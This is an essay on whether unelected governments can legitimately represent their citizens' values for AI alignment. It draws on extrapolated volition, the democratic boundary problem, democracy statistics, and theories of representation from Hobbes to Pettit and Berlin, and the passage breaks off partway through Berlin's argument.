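# Whether non-democratic governments can speak for their citizens' values in AI

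## Taking existing peoples as given, and what that leaves out

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act on the goals people intend for them. Much of it is engineering, but it also requires choosing whose goals count. A company or government that wants a model to reflect the values of a country's people has to decide which people it means and find out what they value. An elected government can point to a vote when it speaks for its citizens, but most of the world's people live under governments they cannot remove through free and fair elections. Do such governments have any claim to speak for their citizens' values, and what should an AI that serves those citizens do when government and population disagree? The background to these questions includes proposals about what a very powerful AI ought to do and the much older field of democratic theory.

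### Extrapolated volition and its base

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early and influential proposal, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with the example of a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his request but fail to help him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's better-informed wish his "volition", and proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on the volition of humankind, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. A plainer name for this is idealized values, as opposed to what people say they want now.

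Yudkowsky describes degrees of extrapolation as distances. At short distance, Fred would agree at once if someone explained where the diamond was. At medium distance, he would find the conclusion obvious only after a long education and much argument. At long distance, his present self could not understand it. The further a claim about Fred's wishes is from anything he would now accept, the less able he is to check it. Yudkowsky therefore wants people who act for others to keep to short distances, and would not believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

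In Yudkowsky's sketch of how an AI might combine many people's volitions, a strong, clear wish held by a tenth of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent. Where people's volitions don't agree, the AI mostly leaves things alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example that nearly everyone wants to be protected from destruction, so an AI should protect them, but it should not meddle with their pizza toppings. The AI may therefore act differently if that tenth is left out of the extrapolation base, the set of people whose idealized values it has the job of serving.

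Yudkowsky would base the extrapolation on everyone now alive. He argues that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and asks readers to imagine the programmers as their enemies. If religious extremists were building the AI and feared getting it wrong, an outsider could not persuade them to extrapolate only the outsider's own side, but might persuade them to include the whole world. They would have to give the outsider the same advice if the outsider were building it. This argument works only on builders who worry about their own mistakes. Yudkowsky sets aside those who simply want to rule, so the argument gives a government that wants AI to entrench itself no reason to include everyone.

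Arbital considers why an AI should extrapolate the values of all living humans rather than a wider or narrower group. It would leave out other mammals because, if people on reflection care about animals, the AI will protect animals anyway, whereas including animals directly might lock in an error. It acknowledges that the same reasoning would let the AI's builders extrapolate only their own values and trust that, on reflection, they would care about everyone else. It includes everyone alive for political reasons. Living people can support the project, permit it or get angry about it, and "everyone alive" is an obvious enough group for people to agree on without bargaining. Small children and uncontacted tribes can no more complain about being left out than the dead can, but they will live in the future that the AI shapes, and Arbital argues that ignoring powerless living people seems worse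 than ignoring powerless dead ones.

A reader commenting below the article disputes that any line stands out so clearly. The reader argues that one might as well weight people by their present influence, include everybody who has ever lived, or count the people who would have existed in future generations. Equal weight for each living person would also reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are best placed to start the conflict that the rule is supposed to prevent. The reader seems right about the kind of argument this is, since the case for counting only living people rests mainly on avoiding conflict, with some appeal to decency, and only weakly on a principle about who belongs.

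Governments have no role in Yudkowsky's scheme. He imagines an AI that works from a readout of each person's brain, or at least an approximate model of each mind, so nobody has to report what the Norwegians or the Vietnamese want. Without such an AI, developers have to learn about people's values from what somebody tells them, and much of that information is sorted by country. Developers then draw on the values of separate peoples, divided by national borders, rather than those of humankind as a whole.

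### Why a vote cannot settle who may vote

Drawing such borders raises what democratic theorists call the boundary problem, the question of who should have the right to take part in which decisions. The people with that right form the demos. The philosopher Arrhenius illustrates the problem with Northern Ireland in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland, while the people of Great Britain had only their government to represent them. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded either boundary as a kind of gerrymander, though both could be sincere democrats. A preliminary referendum on who should vote does not solve the problem, because someone must first decide who votes in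 that one, and so on without end.

Frederick Whelan concluded in a pioneering 1983 article that democratic theory cannot settle who belongs to the people. Democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so the group has to exist beforehand. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question, and in 1989 he came to much the same view as Whelan. Robert Goodin named it the problem of "constituting the demos" in 2007. In a chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Bowman (2022), he objects to Whelan's conclusion because if no principle fixes the electorate, the legitimacy of whatever the electorate enacts is in doubt too. Whelan had acknowledged this, writing that democratic outcomes depend in part on "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belonged.

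Some theorists have looked for a principle to determine who should have a vote, since a vote cannot settle that question itself. One principle includes everyone affected by a decision, and another includes everyone subject to the resulting law. Both tend to extend the electorate well beyond national borders. Dahl thought the affected-interests principle was very likely the best available, but he was uneasy about a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in United States elections. Goodin reports that people who favour the subjection principle quickly back away from it once they see how far it reaches. Arrhenius is more hopeful than Whelan or Dahl. He distinguishes democracy as a practical method from democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, which can be used to judge between different methods and electorates.

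States rely on what may be called the historical settlement, which takes existing states and their citizens as given, without a theory of who ought to belong to which. Beckman (2023) observes in *The Boundaries of Democracy* that nearly every state makes citizenship a condition of belonging to the demos, but adds that this is no reason to think it should be one. The economist Joseph Schumpeter brought the settlement into democratic theory. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he defined democracy as an arrangement in which individuals win the power to decide by competing for the people's vote. Arrhenius points out that this definition does not specify who the people are. Schumpeter left that to each commonwealth. According to the review in Democracy Paradox's *Joseph Schumpeter* (2020), he was willing to allow exclusions by economic status, religion and sex. Elliott (1994) notes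 in *Joseph A. Schumpeter and the Theory of Democracy* that, at the logical extreme, the participating demos could be very narrow.

For deciding whose values an AI should serve, counting all citizens, whether or not their state lets them vote, makes more sense. This still unfairly excludes long-term residents without citizenship from the count in the country where they live. Emigrants raise the opposite problem, and Arrhenius asks whether the Turkish and Kurdish communities in Germany should have a part in decisions in their homelands. A government can also partly control who is counted by writing the citizenship law.

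Taking existing peoples as given lets other work go ahead before the argument over principles is settled. Arbital's contributors give a similar reason for counting the living. Goodin suspects a less noble motive, that people who have the vote do not want to dilute it. He does grant that drawing electorates by geography once had a respectable justification, because people who lived near one another affected one another's lives most.

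### A list of citizens without an agreed voice

The settlement supplies a list of citizens, but not a mandate, which is authorization that citizens have given and can withdraw. In a democracy, citizens give a mandate by electing people to speak for them, whom they can later vote out. Accepting the Danes as a people is therefore different from accepting the Danish government as their voice, though the two are easy to confuse because a democracy has both a list of citizens and a mandate. The list of Saudi citizens may be as definite as the Danish one, but Saudi citizens have never chosen their government in a free national vote and cannot vote it out.

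A defender of unelected governments might reply that every demos also goes back to some undemocratic decision, as Whelan conceded. The defender could then ask why, if the settlement overlooks how a people was formed, it should not also overlook how their government came to power.

No vote could have decided who belongs to a people, since any vote presupposes a list of members. That is a reason to accept existing peoples even though their membership was not democratically chosen, but it does not support accepting existing governments on the same terms. Once there is a list, the people on it can vote on who speaks for them, and can vote again a few years later. The original problem returns only where citizens dispute the list itself, as unionists and nationalists did in Northern Ireland. An unelected government may still have a claim to speak for its people, meaning that others should accept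 its account of their values as theirs. The historical process that settled who belongs to the people does not ground that claim, and theorists of representation disagree about whether anything short of election can.

It helps to keep apart three questions that talk of "a country's values" tends to merge:

- **Who counts?** This is the question of the extrapolation base, and the historical settlement answers it, roughly, with a list of citizens.
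- **Who may speak for them?** This is a question about authority. A free election is the most familiar way to answer it.
- **Is what the speaker says in their name accurate?** This is a question of fact, and in principle a researcher can investigate it without settling who has authority.

A government's authority to speak for its citizens is separate from how accurately it describes their values. An unelected monarch could commission honest opinion research and report the findings faithfully, giving a true account without a mandate. An elected government that won on taxes could announce, with no evidence, that its citizens want AI models to avoid all criticism of religion. It would have a mandate, but its statement might be false. A foreign polling firm might describe a population better than either government and still have no standing to agree to anything on that population's behalf.

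If an AI developer only wants to know what people in a country value, an accurate description is enough, and a government's statement is one piece of evidence among several. Getting the people's consent takes more, because knowing what people would probably agree to is different from having their agreement. A statement may also be true of what citizens now think but false of their idealized values, or the reverse. Yudkowsky's proposal concerns the idealized values, which neither elections nor polls measure directly.

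### How many people live under such governments

A non-democratic government is one that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections. These governments vary widely. China has a single ruling party, and Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states have ruling monarchies. In Myanmar and several Sahel countries, soldiers took power in coups. Russia and Egypt hold multiparty elections that their governments skew in their own favor.

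The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg publishes the most detailed annual count of democracies and autocracies, drawing on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. It classes a country as an electoral democracy if it holds free, fair and recurring elections with universal suffrage, its elected officials have real power, parties can form and compete, and the playing field in speech, media and civil society is reasonably level. It classes countries that fall short as autocracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 6 billion people, or 74 percent of the world's population, live in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005.

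| Type of government | Countries | Share of world population | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 28% | 2.3 billion | China, Saudi Arabia, Myanmar |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% | 3.8 billion | India, Russia, Egypt |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 19% | 1.6 billion | United States, Brazil, South Africa |
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% | 0.6 billion | Denmark, Japan, Chile |

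The total depends on a few judgments near the threshold. Nord and colleagues mark 21 countries as uncertain and give a range of 84 to 105 autocracies. India affects the population figure most. Our World in Data, which uses the same classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India accounts for 1.4 billion of the people who lost them. If India is counted as a democracy, the autocracies' share of the world's population is still about 56 percent.

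Whether an autocracy is closed or electoral affects its claim to speak for its citizens. The ruler of a closed autocracy lacks even a partial mandate from a competitive national election. In an electoral autocracy, citizens do vote, and the result carries some information about whom they support, though the government influences what they hear and whom they can choose. The two types are more alike in how accurately they can be expected to describe their citizens' values. Nord and colleagues find that over the past decade government censorship of the media worsened in 44 countries and media self-censorship in 39, including some democracies. Where journalists hold back, outsiders have fewer ways to check a government's account of what its people value.

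## Arguments about whether an unelected government can represent its people

An unelected government lacks a mandate, but some theories of representation do not require one. Some of these theories would accept almost any regime that controls its territory as its people's representative, while others might accept none that exists today. They also differ over what a government gains from this status, which may be a right to obedience, protection from foreign interference or a place in international negotiations. A government could have any of these without having the right to say what its citizens value.

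### Hobbes and authorization without an end

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave rulers the broadest claim to represent their people. He argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power over them live in a state of war, and that they escape it through an agreement with one another. Each person gives up the right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. Each also agrees to treat whatever that ruler does for the common peace and safety as his own act. A majority picks the ruler, and its choice binds those who voted against it.

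In Hobbes's account, subjects authorize the ruler to act for them, but he promises them nothing in return. Hobbes reasoned that the ruler could not have made a promise to the people as a whole, because without a ruler they are only a crowd, and a crowd cannot be a party to a contract. Since the ruler has promised nothing, his subjects cannot depose him for breaking his word. A subject who accuses him of injustice is complaining about an act that the subject himself authorized. Subjects can therefore never withdraw their authorization, so it falls short of a full mandate, which the people could also revoke.

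Hobbes's theory also covers conquerors. He argued that a victor gains the right to rule when the defeated promise obedience, in words or by other sufficient signs, in exchange for their lives and bodily liberty. Victory alone does not give that right, so a prisoner in chains, who has promised nothing, may kill his captor without injustice. Hobbes rejected the objection that a promise made in fear is void. He replied that people who set up a government by agreement also act from fear, in their case of one another, so if fear cancelled promises, nobody would owe obedience to any government.

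The weakness in that reply is that people who fear one another can still choose among possible protectors, while a defeated population can authorize only the man it fears. If this kind of submission counts as authorization, nearly every government that controls its territory is authorized, including those of China and Saudi Arabia. The exceptions are governments that people are still fighting, such as Myanmar's army, which seized power in 2021 and met armed resistance across much of the country. On Hobbes's terms, the people who took up arms have not authorized the army's rule.

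A ruler can be authorized to act for his subjects and still describe their values inaccurately. Hobbes lets the sovereign judge which doctrines threaten the peace, who may speak to crowds and who examines books before publication. By extension, a sovereign could decide what an AI model may tell people. But the power to control opinion does not give a ruler knowledge of what people privately believe. Hobbes's definition of a person also allows for inaccurate representation, because it includes those who represent another's words or actions "whether truly or by fiction".

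In *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that children and the mad cannot authorize anyone to act for them. Guardians may act on their behalf, but a guardian's actions count as their own only if they gain or recover their reason and then judge those actions reasonable. Some defenders of one-party rule say that citizens are not yet ready to choose their leaders. A government that makes this argument treats itself as a guardian, and on Hobbes's account its statements would not be its citizens' own until the citizens could judge them for themselves.

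### Pitkin and responsiveness

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that theories like Hobbes's explain how someone becomes a representative but not how he should then behave. Her book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still the usual starting point for the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she distinguished formal representation, which consists of authorization and accountability, from three other kinds: standing for people as a symbol, resembling them, and acting in their interests.

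An unelected government can represent its people in some of these ways. A monarch can symbolize a nation, as a flag does, if people respond to him that way, but this tells an outsider little about their views on inequality or religious freedom. An unelected government can also include people who resemble those it governs. China's National People's Congress has deputies from all 55 of the country's recognized ethnic minorities, although the Communist Party controls who can become a deputy. A deputy who shares a minority's language and customs could describe its values well, provided that he can safely report views the Party dislikes.

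Pitkin gave most weight to acting in people's interests in a way that responds to them. In her view, a representative may sometimes go against people's wishes, but he needs a good reason based on their interests, and he should not be persistently at odds with them. A dictator who usually followed weekly opinion polls would give his citizens much of what they want, but he could stop at any time. Pitkin thought that a representative government must always be ready to respond to its people and must have institutions through which they can make their wishes known. She was reluctant to call any system representative unless it held regular and genuine elections.

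Unelected governments can be constrained without elections, but mainly by people other than ordinary citizens. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, whose work on international organizations the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, list seven sources of constraint on the powerful: superiors, supervising bodies, funders, courts, markets, peers and public reputation. Unelected governments face several of these. Lenders can refuse them money, investors can leave, and a ruling party can punish its own officials, as China's does through its discipline commission. Officials therefore learn to satisfy lenders, investors and party superiors. Ordinary citizens have some influence through the government's reputation, but a government that controls the press controls much of that too.

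Jane Mansbridge describes a form of representation that depends less on punishing representatives. People choose a representative who already wants what they want, and who then explains his decisions to them, ideally in an exchange where they can question him. An unelected government could also explain its decisions, and some publish draft laws and invite comments. But citizens of these governments had no part in choosing someone who shares their aims.

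Electoral autocracies are a harder case. Their elections are skewed, but in the regimes that Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way describe, they are mostly free of massive fraud. In India, which Nord and colleagues class as an electoral autocracy, the ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election. In Russia that year, officials kept the only openly anti-war presidential candidate off the ballot. Indian voters have given their government a partial authorization that they can withdraw, so grouping the two countries together would be misleading.

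David Plotke has argued that the emphasis on elections as a test of representation suited the West in the Cold War, because it separated Western democracies from the one-party Soviet bloc. This may explain why theorists liked the test, but a politically convenient test can still be a good one. Pitkin's reason for it, that people need some way to influence their government that does not depend on the ruler's mood, applies as much to Western governments as to Soviet ones.

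### Who has to accept the claim

In a 2006 article, Andrew Rehfeld dropped the assumption that representation must be democratic. On his theory, someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts him as one, by whatever rules it uses. A dictatorship's ambassador to the United Nations is therefore a representative, because the other member states accept him under their rules, even if few people at home know his name. This fits ordinary usage, since few people, including those who object to North Korea's government, would deny that its ambassador represents North Korea. He can be a representative in this sense whether or not he ought to be one.

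Under Rehfeld's theory, any government that other states recognize counts as a representative when the audience consists of states, but the audience changes with the purpose. If an AI company decided to treat a ministry's guidelines as a statement of the country's values, the ministry would be the country's representative on values for that company. The company would still need a reason for its decision, which the theory does not provide because it only describes how representation works.

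Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) treats representation as a series of claims, made to an audience, that somebody stands for others. Each claim also portrays those others. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, claims in its constitution to represent the fundamental interests of the great majority of the Chinese people, and so portrays the Chinese as a people with fundamental interests in common. For Saward, the democratic legitimacy of such a claim depends on whether the people concerned accept it under reasonable conditions for judging it, such as being able to hear rival claims and to say no.

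Silence is therefore hard to interpret. It may mean that people don't mind if they can object safely, but where the government imprisons its critics, even loud approval may be preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one does not hold for fear of the consequences of stating one's own. A government that punishes people for rejecting its claim to speak for them removes the evidence that could have supported that claim. Still, Saward's approach lets an outsider assess each claim separately. For example, the Vietnamese government's claim that the Vietnamese value national independence is easier to believe if the government's critics in exile say the same.

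Laura Montanaro (2012) argues that self-appointed representatives, such as advocacy organizations and celebrities who campaign for the poor, can be legitimate if the people whose interests are at stake have some way to authorize them and hold them to account. Those people might join the organization, stop supporting it or contradict it in public. An unelected government is also self-appointed, but its citizens can seldom leave it as they would leave a charity, and they may be imprisoned for contradicting it. An exiled opposition movement may well have more support than the government it opposes, but it too has to show that people inside the country endorse it.

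### Rawls's decent peoples

The American philosopher John Rawls gave a more favorable account of some societies without democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asked which of them liberal democracies should respect as equals, and described a kind of society that he called a decent people. It does not treat its members as free and equal citizens with one vote each, but it meets four conditions:

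- It has no aggressive aims and pursues its interests through trade, diplomacy and other peaceful means.
- Its law secures basic human rights. These include subsistence and security, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, some liberty of conscience, personal property, and similar treatment of similar cases.
- Its law imposes duties that members can recognize as moral duties, and not merely as orders with force behind them.
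- Its judges and officials sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves the common good, and are willing to defend it in public.

The law must also provide for what Rawls called a decent consultation hierarchy. He illustrated it with an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but other religions can practice without fear. Consultation there works roughly as follows:

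1. Everyone belongs to a group, and the government must consult every group.
2. A body speaks for each group, and at least some of its members come from the group and share its basic interests.
3. People can express dissent at some stage, often when their group selects its representatives.
4. The rulers weigh what each body has told them and decide in line with the country's special priorities, such as building a decent Muslim society that respects its minorities. These priorities have to fit a scheme of cooperation whose terms are explicit and fair.
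5. Officials who are asked to justify a decision must address the merits of the objection. They may not dismiss dissenters as incompetent.
6. Dissenters who remain unsatisfied can protest again if they explain why, and the government owes them a fuller reply.

Rawls knew that a group's leaders may ignore some of its members. He suggested, for example, that where women have been oppressed, most members of the bodies representing them should be people whose rights have been violated. In Kazanistan, the society he imagined, dissent has already brought important reforms in women's rights. He also required decent societies to allow emigration and help those who want to leave.

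A government that really followed this procedure would have a much better claim to state its people's values than one that merely held power, because it would have heard from every group and given dissenters a chance to correct it. But the rulers hear each group's position, so doubters within a religious minority may go unheard. The rulers must also decide what serves the common good, which is a different task from reporting what people think.

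It is not clear that any existing non-democratic government meets Rawls's standard of decency. Rawls did not assume that any did, and he remarked that consultation in Islamic political institutions has often served to let the ruler obtain a pledge of loyalty or measure the opposition. Saudi Arabia has a Consultative Council, but the king appoints its members and the country does not allow non-Muslims to worship in public. Kuwait came nearer, with an elected assembly that could question ministers, but the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years. Any consultation that the ruler can end has this weakness. Rawls acknowledged that some writers think only full democratic rights can prevent violations of human rights. He did not dispute this, and said he was asking only whether one could imagine a decent society without democracy and should tolerate it. If those writers are right, no real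 society without democracy is decent.

Simon Caney and Blain Neufeld argue that Rawls's idea of a decent society conflicts with his own work on liberal democracy. Rawls held that free people will continue to disagree about religion and morality, and that only oppressive state power could keep them all loyal to a single doctrine. A decent society also has minorities and dissenters, yet its idea of the common good comes from one religion or philosophy. By Rawls's reasoning, it seems to need oppression to hold together, so he cannot simply assume that its members support it freely. Neufeld's *Civic respect, political liberalism, and non-liberal societies* (2005) also discusses the objection that liberal democracies should not treat societies as equals if they deny their citizens basic democratic rights.

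Maffettone (2015), in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, replies that a state can limit differences among its people without oppressing them, as all states do to some extent. Calling a use of power oppressive requires a standard for how states should use power, and the critics take theirs from liberalism. They therefore assume that every society should be liberal, which is the point in dispute. This is a fair defense of tolerating decent peoples, but it gives less reason to think their governments' reports are accurate. Whether or not pressure to follow an official doctrine counts as oppression, it affects what people will say to a consultative council, so the rulers may hear their own doctrine repeated back to them.

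Another objection is that a society which ranks its own members unequally cannot ask other societies to treat it as an equal. Rawls answered that a government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, although only the Catholic Church has a hierarchy. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that a group can be consulted as an equal without its representative sharing its members' views. A bishop may speak with full authority for his church while many Catholics in his diocese disagree with him about contraception.

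Rawls's society of equal peoples excludes the regimes he called benevolent absolutisms, which respect human rights but give their members no meaningful part in political decisions. Huseby (2018), in *In or Out?*, finds the position of these regimes awkward. Their rulers can sign treaties, keep the peace and obey international law as well as anyone, so liberal peoples have no grounds for sanctions against them, yet the regimes do not count as representing a people. He proposes making a crucial part of political participation a human right, which would allow sanctions against them. He takes it as clear that a leadership can honor international law without properly representing its people.

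### Walzer's presumption of fit

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer opposed invading countries to improve their governments, even undemocratic ones, and critics complained that he was protecting tyrants. Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, answered that he was protecting political communities, whose members have obligations to one another. He argued that a government is only its community's instrument and may sometimes turn against it.

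Walzer describes a state as the union of a people and its government. He argues that foreigners know too little about the history, loyalties and resentments behind that union to judge it well, so they should presume a "fit" between the community and its government. This means presuming that the people are governed in keeping with their own traditions, not by a gang that serves itself. Foreigners should also presume that citizens would resist an invasion. In his view, both presumptions express respect for a historic community, and foreigners need no evidence about a particular government to make them.

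For Walzer, legitimacy therefore means different things at home and abroad. A government is legitimate at home if it actually represents the political life of its people. If it does not, they have a right to rebel, though they may hold back out of prudence, habit or personal loyalty. Foreign officials must still act as if it were legitimate, meaning that they must not make war on it. But he writes that, whatever its citizens believe, others can argue that an undemocratic government "does not and cannot represent the political community".

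The presumption lapses when the lack of fit between a government and its people is radically apparent. This happens when a nation inside an empire or multinational state is in active revolt, or when a government massacres or enslaves its own people or expels very large numbers of them. Walzer's example is Bangladesh, where the killing of tens of thousands and the flight of millions could each have justified India's intervention in 1971. He also lets a foreign power join a civil war to offset another power's intervention, but this rule does not depend on which side the people support. Ordinary oppression does not end the presumption, because by democratic standards most states in history have been oppressive.

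Under these rules, foreigners owe the presumption to nearly every existing state, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Myanmar is one of the exceptions because its army drove more than 700,000 members of the Rohingya minority out of the country in 2017. Walzer's critics raised the case of apartheid South Africa. He noted that black activists there already described their condition as close to slavery and their struggle as national liberation, and either description, if accurate, would have made the country an exception.

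Walzer tests the idea with an imaginary Algeria. Revolutionaries promise a secular democracy, but their revolution produces a brutal religious dictatorship that returns women to subordination. The regime has deep roots in the country's history and culture, although nobody has tested its popularity democratically. Sweden has a chemical that, if added to the water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats with no sense of loss. Walzer prefers Swedish social democracy but is certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical. He says Algerian religion and politics are values for the Algerians, even though individual Algerians did not choose them from a range of alternatives.

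In this example the author simply states that the regime is authentically Algerian. Foreigners judging a real dictatorship have no such assurance, as critics pointed out. In *The Romance of the Nation State* (1980), Luban argues that the unified nation-state is a myth that obscures class conflict, violence and repression. Gerald Doppelt asked why the result of a civil war should count as self-determination if it reflects only which side had more soldiers. Richard Wasserstrom added that a modern state can control its citizens without their real consent.

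Walzer replies to Doppelt that armies are social institutions. Soldiers come from families, villages and classes, and they will not fight for long for a regime that has no support. Against Wasserstrom he cites Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign in 1978, built a broader alliance and overthrew the Somoza government in 1979. If foreigners had rescued them after the first defeat, he argues, Nicaraguans would have missed the bargaining that shaped the new regime. These replies show that a long-lasting regime usually has some support. But Walzer concedes that this support may be ignorant, passive or bewildered, which would make it weak evidence of what people value.

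Charles Beitz, another of the original critics, returned to the dispute almost thirty years later in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009), where he finds the word "fit" ambiguous. Walzer uses it for something outsiders must presume, for the standard of legitimacy itself, and for a fact that can hold even when a state is objectively illegitimate. A defender of an unelected government could exploit this ambiguity by treating a presumption that outsiders owe that government as a finding about its people.

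Walzer himself observes that revolutions often come as a surprise, as in the Shah's Iran, when political currents that nobody had seen suddenly surfaced. He offers this as a reason for foreigners not to conclude that self-determination has failed, but it is equally a reason not to take a country's quiet as evidence that its people agree with their government. What the Shah's ministers said about Iranian values in 1975 would have been a poor guide to what happened in 1979.

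### Rule by the able and virtuous

Other defenses of unelected government rest on the quality of the rulers. In *The China Model* (2015), the Canadian political theorist Daniel Bell defends a system he calls political meritocracy. Citizens elect village officials, and the state chooses higher officials by their examination results and their record in lower posts. Leaders chosen this way are meant to be capable and public-spirited, and to look after people whom voters tend to neglect, such as future generations. Bell presents this as an ideal that China only partly meets.

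The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit rejects merit as a justification for a state's power. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) takes the division of the world into states as given and leaves aside how a state should decide who its citizens are. He argues that no one can abolish the system of states, so there is little practical point in asking whether it should exist. People can, however, change how a particular state uses its power, so it makes sense to ask whether that use is justified. His reasoning further supports accepting existing peoples without accepting existing governments.

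Pettit compares a population under a kind dictator to slaves with a kind master. The master may let them do as they please, but only for as long as he wants to. Supporters of the American colonists made the same complaint about Parliament in the eighteenth century. When Parliament repealed the unpopular Stamp Act in 1766, it also declared that it had full power to make laws binding the colonies, which angered the colonists despite the repeal.

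A meritocrat could answer that virtue is more dependable than kindness, since a virtuous ruler treats people well even when he gains nothing by it. Pettit accepts the distinction but does not think it is enough. Virtuous rulers can still have lapses or become corrupt, and power gives them new temptations and better ways to hide what they have done. Citizens would still depend on the rulers' goodwill. For Pettit, a state is legitimate to the extent that citizens share equally in controlling what it does in their name. Flawed democracies therefore fall short too, but a closed autocracy falls much further short, however competent its officials.

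This argument is about power, so virtuous experts might still describe their citizens' values accurately. But a meritocracy does not necessarily select for that skill. An official whose promotion depends on his superiors learns what they like to hear, and success in building railways doesn't show that he understands people's moral views. Bell himself has suggested that a referendum could win popular consent for the system. A free vote would give it the authorization that merit alone does not provide, and a promise to repeat the vote would let citizens withdraw that authorization.

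Pettit also considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does everything citizens might wish, an idea similar to Yudkowsky's. He doubts that any machine could keep up with changes in technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests. That objection depends on how capable the machine is, but his other one would apply even to the best machine imaginable, because someone must still decide how to put it in charge and how people can question it afterward.

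### Why protection from interference gives no right to speak

Rawls and Walzer argue against outside interference with some non-democratic governments, but their arguments give no reason to believe what those governments say about their citizens. One can oppose an invasion because it kills people and imposes foreign plans in place of choices the population might have made for itself, and still doubt the government's claims. Similarly, neighbors should not break into a house just because they dislike how the parents run it, but if the parents announce what their teenage children believe, the neighbors may doubt it and ask the children.

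A seat at the United Nations gives other states someone who can cast a vote, sign a treaty and answer for the country if it breaks its word. They can decide who that is under their own rules on credentials, without finding out whether the population agrees with that person. Huseby points out that a benevolent absolutism can act in the world and keep its agreements whether or not it properly represents anyone. Its foreign minister can bind the state by signing a treaty, but no one has to accept the minister's account of what the public thinks about religion or free speech.

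The same separation applies to domestic law. Pettit argues that people should generally obey fair laws because the laws are fair and help people coordinate, whether or not the state that made them is legitimate. This is why foreign residents, who have no vote, should generally obey them too. An AI company in Vietnam may likewise have to follow a rule about what its model can say about the Communist Party, but it can do so without recording the rule as a Vietnamese value. Whether it should comply with an unfair rule is a separate question.

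Walzer argues that foreigners know too little about a community to invade it. Their ignorance is a weaker reason to let its government describe its values, because researchers can learn more by asking citizens, which takes no decision out of the citizens' hands. Walzer lets foreigners argue publicly about whether a state has its citizens' consent, and forbids them only to go to war over the answer. His Algerian example is more useful as a warning against an AI company using its model to replace a people's values with ones it prefers. Consulting only the government would be a poor safeguard against this, since a government may also want to change its people's values.

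The table sets out the condition in each theory, the governments without free elections that would meet it, and what they would gain.

| Theory | What must be true | Governments without free elections that qualify | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Subjects have submitted, even out of fear | Nearly all that control their territory | A right to obedience and control over public doctrine |
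| Pitkin | The government acts in people's interests and has institutions that keep it responsive | None fully; some electoral autocracies in part | Standing as a representative government |
| Rehfeld | The relevant audience accepts the representative under its own rules | All that other states recognize, when the audience is states | The role of representative before that audience |
| Saward | The people concerned accept the claim and could safely reject it | Perhaps some, for particular claims | Democratic legitimacy for that claim |
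| Montanaro | The people affected can authorize the speaker and hold it to account | Few, if any | Legitimacy as a self-appointed representative |
| Rawls | The society is peaceful, respects human rights and consults every group | No clear case | Respect as an equal people |
| Walzer | No nation in revolt, massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion | Most | Protection from invasion |
| Bell | Selection produces able and virtuous leaders | China in part, by his account | A justification for ruling |
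| Pettit | Citizens share equally in control of the state | None fully; some electoral autocracies to a small degree | Legitimacy, to the same degree |

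## Arguments about who can say what citizens would want on reflection

Outsiders can check a government's account of what its people want now, at least in principle, by asking them. A claim about what they would want on reflection is harder to check. Suppose most citizens of a one-party state tell a safe, anonymous poll that they want competing parties. Their government can no longer credibly claim that most of them want one-party rule, but it can still claim that they would want it if they understood what happened in Libya after 2011. The poll does not refute this, because it measured only what people want given what they know now.

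Claims about what citizens would want if they were better informed are sometimes reasonable. Parents who refuse a vaccine because of a false rumor would often accept it if they knew the facts. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for the wrong box because he is mistaken about which one holds a diamond, and he would ask for the other if he knew where the diamond was. But it is hard to distinguish a fair prediction of what better-informed citizens would want from an excuse for ignoring what citizens want now.

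### Berlin on rulers who act for people's "real" selves

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1958, distinguished negative liberty, which is freedom from interference, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. The second idea seems harmless. But people also speak of being slaves to their passions, which suggests that a higher self ought to rule a lower one, and then a ruler can claim to speak for the higher self. In Berlin's account, the ruler's reasoning goes through these steps:

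1. It is sometimes right to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened.
2. The ruler knows what they need better than they do, and they would not resist if they were as rational and wise as he is.
3. They already want it, because a hidden rational self inside them is aiming at what their everyday self rejects.
4. He is therefore not coercing them at all, since he is only carrying out their own will.

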